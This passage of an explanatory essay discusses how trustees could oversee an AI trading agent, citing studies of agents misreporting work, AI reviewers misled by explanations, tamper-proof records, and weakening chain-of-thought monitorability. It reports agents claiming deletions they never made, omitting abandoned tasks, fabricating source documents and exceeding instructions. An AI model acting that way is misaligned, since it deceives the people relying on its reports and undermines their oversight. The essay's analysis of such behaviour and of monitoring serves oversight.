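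There is better evidence that newer models misreport other kinds of work. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account. It ran out of permitted queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove items in a music account. It made the additions, but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. In its report, it listed the additions and marked the task complete, but didn't mention the removals.

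These cases were selected, so they show that such reports occur but not how often. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents under neutral instructions with agents that had an incentive to misreport, such as a penalty for admitting that some code was unfinished. The incentive raised the rate of deception in all three kinds of task tested. Trustees who threaten to replace an agent after one bad month might therefore get less accurate reports from it.

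### Reviewers who read the explanation

If the trustees have another AI system review the agent's trades, they must decide whether to show the reviewer the agent's explanations. Luo and colleagues tested four reviewing models on 256 orders from the older DeepSeek trader. The market software had accepted 128 of these orders and rejected the other 128 because they broke a trading rule or the account could not cover them.

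Each reviewer judged the orders under four conditions. In the first, it saw only the rules, the state of the account and the order. In the second, it also saw the trader's reasoning and its statement about compliance. The third added an instruction to check the order and the trader's claims against the account, item by item. The fourth replaced that instruction with the software's verdict.

Claude Fable 5.1 accepted 8 of the 128 bad orders without the trader's explanation, 19 with it, and 2 when it was also told to check. All four conditions included a warning not to treat the explanation as authoritative, so a general warning was not enough to prevent the increase. The table gives the percentage of bad orders each reviewer accepted, excluding unusable answers.

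| Reviewer | Order and account only | With explanation | With explanation and instruction to check | With explanation and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.2 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 18.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 0.9 |

The explanation and the instruction to check had clear effects only on Claude Fable. For the other three models, chance could explain the differences, and Kimi K3 even did slightly better with the explanation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted one in seven bad orders even when it could see that the software had rejected them.

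All the wrongly accepted orders exceeded the account's cash, holdings or borrowing limit. Claude Fable with the explanation missed 19 of the 64 such orders, or about 30 per cent. None of the wrongly accepted orders broke the price limit or the ban on reselling shares bought the same day. To catch the orders that were missed, a reviewer had to do calculations with the account's figures instead of recognising a forbidden trade.

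Luo and colleagues caution that they added the trader's reasoning and its statement about compliance together, so they can't say which of them misled Claude Fable, or whether persuasive writing played a part. They also didn't test the instruction to check on its own, without the explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reading the explanation helps or hurts a careful reviewer. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible to have the reviewer decide from the records before reading the explanation.

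### Records the agent cannot write

Investment funds have long used independent record-keepers to guard against managers who misreport. A custodian, often a bank, usually holds the fund's assets, and an administrator values them and calculates each investor's share. The manager decides what to buy but does not keep the official record of what the fund owns. If the manager tells investors that the fund owns 10,000 shares of a company but the custodian holds only 6,000, an auditor can find the difference without understanding the manager's strategy.

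Clients of the New York financier Bernard Madoff lacked this protection. Madoff's own firm managed their money, acted as custodian and sent out the statements. Staff looked up past share prices and invented trades that would have produced the desired returns, so a client who checked the prices on a statement against an old newspaper would usually have found them plausible. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. Some funds that passed their investors' money to Madoff had named an outside bank as custodian, but the bank had delegated the job back to Madoff's firm.

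An AI agent can undermine its records in much the same way. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not obtain a document they needed, such as a medical record, so they wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and used it as their source. Anyone who checked the agent's report against that file would have found that the two matched. A log therefore has to come from software that the agent can't edit, and it has to record events as they happen, not the agent's later description of them.

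For the endowment, the broker can supply the orders and trades to go with the custodian's list of holdings. The software that runs the agent can record every message and document the agent receives and when it arrived. It should send each entry straight to storage that neither the agent nor the vendor's staff can alter.

Much of the monthly report could then come directly from these records. In Tian and colleagues' study, the cash and holdings in the software's own accounts matched the recorded trades in every round, including those where DeepSeek's report was wrong. The trustees had better take such figures from the accounts and leave the agent to write only what the accounts don't contain, mainly its reasons. (Matching accounts aren't proof that the trades took place, since Madoff's books could have matched too. The trades themselves must come from the broker.)

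Somebody still has to compare the agent's narrative with the records. If they look for the trade behind each sentence of the narrative, they will find false statements. To find omissions, they have to look in the narrative for each large trade or new kind of asset in the records, and they would find the crash insurance immediately that way. An agent that places 300 orders a day places about 6,000 a month, so they would need to group the orders first, and bad grouping could also hide something.

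Reasons are harder to check. If the agent sold its bank shares at 10:02 and blames an article published at 10:40, the reason is false. Even if the log shows that the agent opened the article before selling, it may have sold for some other reason. In the GPT-4 experiment, a log of incoming messages would have shown that the merger tip arrived before the purchase. This would have given the manager good grounds for suspicion, but not proof that the tip caused the purchase.

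### A true account of last month

Even with complete and accurate records, the trustees would know what the agent had done but not what it would do if a large bank failed. Accurate reports are also not evidence of good results. In the one full week that Tian and colleagues studied, all ten models lost money, though seven had perfect scores for reporting. Those seven included the model that lost the most, 1.4 per cent.

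Their study also included a very small forecast. When a model placed orders, it could promise to hold at least a certain share of its account in cash immediately afterwards, or to keep each holding within a certain size. In rounds with orders, about 94 per cent of the reports on what had just happened were accurate, but the models kept only 63 per cent of these promises.

Most of the broken promises came from rounds in which the platform's risk limits blocked the orders, leaving the portfolio as it was. The models kept 28 per cent of their promises in those rounds and 93 per cent when the orders went through. They were fairly good at working out what their trades would do to the portfolio, but they often didn't anticipate that the platform would stop them, even though they were predicting only the next few moments.

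Good records help with longer forecasts. After two years, the trustees could look up how the agent changed its holdings each time share prices fell by 5 per cent, and expect it to do something similar next time. They would have to assume that the vendor had not replaced the model, and they would still have no record of how it behaves when prices fall by 30 per cent.

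## Whether an agent's explanations help people predict it

To predict what the agent will do in a new situation, the trustees can watch it, or ask it to explain its choices and base their prediction on its explanations.

### Predicting from watching

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested how well people predict an AI system they have watched. They had 119 students play a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags on the moon. After 30 practice rounds, the students watched the first half to three-quarters of 40 recorded landing attempts, 20 by an AI system and 20 by a human. They guessed whether each would succeed and could earn money for correct guesses. The recorded attempts by the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

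Students who knew whether a human or an AI was flying correctly predicted 54.2 per cent of the AI's failures and 65.9 per cent of the human's. For successes, the figures were 61.6 per cent for the AI and 69.8 per cent for the human. Students who didn't know who was flying also found the AI harder to predict, so the gap probably came from how it flew. People often steadied the ship over the target before coming down. The AI, which had learned by trial and error, tended to steer outside the flags and then slide across the ground between them.

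The students didn't notice the gap, and estimated that they had got about the same number of guesses right for the AI as for the human. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate, so learning to do a job well may not help someone predict an AI that does it differently.

About 60 per cent of the landings succeeded, so always guessing "success" would have been right about 60 per cent of the time, while the students who knew they were watching the AI were right about 59 per cent of the time. They had still learned something, because they correctly predicted some failures, and always guessing "success" would have missed every one. But when they predicted that the AI would fail, they were right only about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for predictions that the human would fail. A supervisor who took the controls whenever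 they expected the AI to fail would have interrupted slightly more good landings than bad ones.

The trustees would have longer to get to know their agent, and unlike the students they would find out how each episode ended. But they would see far fewer similar episodes.

### What an explanation adds

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour on new inputs. Researchers can use it to test explanations without knowing what happened inside the system. An observer predicts the system's answers to new questions, first without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. If the explanation is informative, the second set of predictions should be more accurate.

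Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the error rate falls from 30 to 21 per cent, and the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent is also 9 points, but the gain is 90 per cent because the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

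Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about medicine, business and personal finances. For a typical pair, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a second patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol.

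Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, removing between 11 and 36.5 per cent of the mistakes and raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining mistakes occurred because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Explanations from one of the Qwen models removed 36 per cent of the mistakes, but even always predicting that model's most likely answer would have removed only 78 per cent.

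Suppose the trustees can tell which of their two draft mandates is harmful 70 per cent of the time. If explanations removed 36.5 per cent of their errors, the largest gain Mayne and colleagues measured, they would be right 81 per cent of the time. When the hidden harm is 8, that raises the average value of the opaque strategy from 7.6 to about 8.5, a useful improvement on the 7 they would get from a strategy they fully understand. When the harm is 30, the opaque strategy is better only if they are right more than 90 per cent of the time. Explanations would have to remove more than two-thirds of their errors, nearly twice the largest measured gain.

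The gain from explanations also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 per cent on questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. Weighing a higher return against the college's scholarships is arguably closer to a moral dilemma than to a question about diabetes.

One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

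Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. About 6 to 15 per cent of cases met this definition, depending on the model. Very small models had the highest rates, but leading models still had rates mostly between 6 and 9 per cent. Asking a second predictor wouldn't have helped in these cases, because all five made the same mistake.

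### Whether the agent knows itself better than others do

People often ask an agent to explain itself because they assume it has access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped prediction slightly more. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the gain in prediction was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from another family. For the other four model families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3 percentage points.

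So a model that knew nothing about the one it was explaining could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A sensible account of why someone might give an answer helps to predict their other answers, whoever writes it. Trustees who worry that their agent has a reason to misreport could ask an independent model to explain the agent's trades and lose little predictive value, at least if the result carries over from medical questions to trading.

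The result is less encouraging about what explanations contain. If an outsider can write nearly the same explanation, most of its content is about the problem rather than this particular agent. The trustees could learn from it what any reasonable investor would do when interest rates rise, but they are mainly worried about how their agent differs from a reasonable investor.

### When people make the predictions

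All the predictors in that study were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both models and people. Its 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. For example, a volunteer might see GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car.

The volunteers were right 61.4 per cent of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. That is a normalized gain of about 5 per cent, and with roughly 700 predictions in each condition it could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

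Hong and Roth also had two models make such predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess, and part of the gain may be because explanations made them do so less often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models' predictions are therefore a poor substitute for people's here, and the gains Mayne and colleagues found may be larger than the trustees would get from reading the same explanations.

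The volunteers' notes suggest why explanations helped so little. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question, but they had no basis for a prediction when the question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations also distracted them. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be in danger, and got the answer wrong.

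GPT-4 is an old model and 28 people is a small sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because it can make an explanation worse than no explanation. If the hidden harm is 30, trustees who know they are mostly guessing will choose the strategy they understand, which is worth 7. But if the agent's explanations make them 95 per cent sure which draft is safe, and they are right only 63.4 per cent of the time, they will choose the opaque strategy expecting 8.5 on average and get about −1.

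Trustees can protect themselves by writing down their predictions and scoring them. If they are right only six times in ten when they feel sure, they will find out within a few dozen predictions, as long as the predictions are about things that happen often.

### Reasoning beforehand and reasons afterwards

An agent's explanation might be the reasoning it wrote while making a decision or a justification it wrote afterwards. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared these with a third kind, which shows the part of the text that most affected the answer. A program finds that part by altering the text piece by piece and checking how the answer changes.

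Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the smallest and largest increases, among the three models, in the percentage of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
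| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase, quoted in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluency was no guide to usefulness. A clumsy template that quoted one sentence did several times better than a smooth paraphrase of the influential text. The trustees' monthly report is most like the justification written afterwards, which did little for the predictor here. (The ranking may depend on the task. In the January study, justifications helped the model predictors about as much as step-by-step reasoning did.)

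Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning carried over to predicting models that had not written it. When GPT-5-mini read the reasoning of Meta's Llama model, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24 points, and its predictions of the other models' answers improved by 18 points on average. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its reasoning, the model pointed out that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. A predictor that reads this can guess that any careful model will decline to answer.

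Step-by-step reasoning is also becoming a less dependable source of information about agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

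If an agent can decide what to buy without writing down its reasoning, the trustees may have only justifications written after the decision. These can still help people predict the agent, as Mayne and colleagues found with models that don't write out their reasoning first, but they contain only what the agent chooses to mention.

### Training models to be more predictable

Developers can try to train models to explain themselves better. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict its answers. They began with questions with a planted cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. When the reasoning didn't make that answer clear, the first model rewrote it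 to state the cue's influence, and Hase and Potts trained the model on the new version.

In one example, the model had to judge whether it was wrong for someone to eat the last doughnut when their husband had said he was saving it. The user added that they thought it was fine, and the model agreed. Before training, the model's reasoning didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

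The training was very effective for planted cues. On one question set, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. A score combining detections and false alarms rose by about 35 points, but it hardly rose for cues that argued *against* an answer. On ordinary related questions with no planted cue, separate training raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, this improvement came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning.

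Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of training. An agent could therefore learn to admit reliably when a broker's recommendation had swayed it without becoming any easier to predict in a bank failure.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma model misread a short function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma said the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names had apparently misled it, because when an investigating AI agent renamed the two numbers a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

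Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of experiments like this to test whether anything helps an outside model predict which changes will affect behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed change, with or without access to one of three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output included such a connection for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that affected behaviour.

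Training a model to predict how changes would affect its own behaviour worked better, and made it about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 predicting that behaviour as an outside observer. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first just as well as the first predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign that models have special access to their own reasons, whereas Mayne and colleagues did. Both results could be right, because the two studies measured different things, but even the advantage Mayne and colleagues found was small.

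Training models to write explanations in their own words had mixed results. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A trustee who understands the agent well might therefore predict its behavior better without reading its explanations.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a copy of a small reasoning model to forecast the original's behavior without using explanations. The copy read one piece of the original's reasoning and estimated how likely the original was to repeat its answer, or how much the answer would change if part of the question were missing. To get training data, they ran the original ten times on each version of a question.

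The trained forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. So the reasoning contained information about future behaviour that very capable models couldn't extract by reading it.

With a forecaster like this, the trustees might learn that the agent has an 80 per cent chance of making the same trade again, and they could use that number without understanding what it was based on. But Levy and colleagues found that the forecaster had to start as a copy of the model it was predicting. A vendor that rents its model from a large AI company usually can't get such a copy. Someone would also have to retrain the forecaster whenever the model changed.

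### From one answer to a strategy

All these experiments are about single answers, and in most of them the new question closely resembles the old one. For the trustees, a comparable task would be to predict whether the agent would still sell its airline shares if oil had risen by 4 per cent instead of 3. Predicting what the agent would do in a bank failure is a different task, because many things would change at once.

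Mayne and colleagues avoided distant cases, and an example they cite from earlier work shows why. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1. Someone then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation is accurate, but it doesn't help unless they know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. In the same way, the agent might truthfully explain that it sells the shares of any bank it expects to need a rescue. But to predict its trades in a crisis, the trustees would also have to know which banks it will expect to need one.

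A strategy also consists of many choices, and mistakes in predicting them matter less if they cancel out. Suppose the agent will make 100 purchases before September, each worth 1 per cent of the fund. The trustees predict that 30 will be assets the college can sell within a month, which is more than the 20 it needs. They are wrong about 21 of the 100 purchases. If the errors go both ways about equally, the college can sell close to 30 per cent of the fund within a month. If all 21 are assets the trustees wrongly thought would be easy to sell, it can sell only 9 per cent and can't pay the scholarships.

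Relying on explanations makes the second case more likely, because if the agent's account of how it weighs return against ease of sale is slightly wrong, it will be wrong in the same direction every time the trustees use it. If their mistakes were unrelated, the trustees could forecast September much better with the same 79 per cent accuracy.

Errors also compound. If the trustees expect the agent to buy bonds in March and it buys property instead, their forecast for April starts from a portfolio that doesn't exist. They can correct this each month by restarting from the custodian's list of holdings, so a forecast for next month should be more reliable than one for next September. The agent can explain only its own behavior, but what it does in September will also depend on how other traders have responded to it by then, just as the algorithms that learned to hold back from competing depended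 on how others responded to them.

No published experiment seems to have asked people to read a language-model agent's explanations and then forecast months of its behaviour. The closest evidence is about people's experience of long tasks they have handed to agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, for example by exceeding its instructions or claiming to have done something it hadn't. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate such failures. The users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice, and they expected a failure to be harder to notice if they had never experienced it.

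These are users' opinions about noticing failures, not tests of prediction. But if the users are right, a principal who watches an agent for a long time will learn least about its most important failures. The principal also won't know to ask the agent about a kind of failure they have never come across.

### Testing an explanation instead of believing it

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a model doesn't need to predict how it would respond to a changed question, because they can test it. The trustees could do this with a copy of their agent. Suppose it sold its bank shares and explained that it was reacting to a profit warning. A log alone can't confirm that explanation, but the trustees could rerun that morning 30 times without the warning. If the agent still sells in 26 of the reruns, the warning made little difference, and the trustees shouldn't expect the agent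 to keep its bank shares just because there is no such warning.

Used like this, an explanation gives the trustees something to test. It can be valuable even if it is often wrong, because a wrong one costs them only the price of the test. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 per investigation, each typically including 5 to 15 experiments. Rerunning a trading agent with all its data would cost more, but probably very little compared with the fees on a $200 million fund.

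The trustees can test forecasts in the same way. They could ask the agent what it would hold after a 30 per cent fall in share prices, then give a copy of it invented prices that show such a fall. If the agent's answers match what the copy does in dozens of varied trials, the trustees have some reason to rely on its answers to similar questions until the vendor replaces the model. The test works best for decisions that depend on information the trustees can supply, such as prices, news and the current portfolio. It works much less well when the results depend on how other traders react over months.
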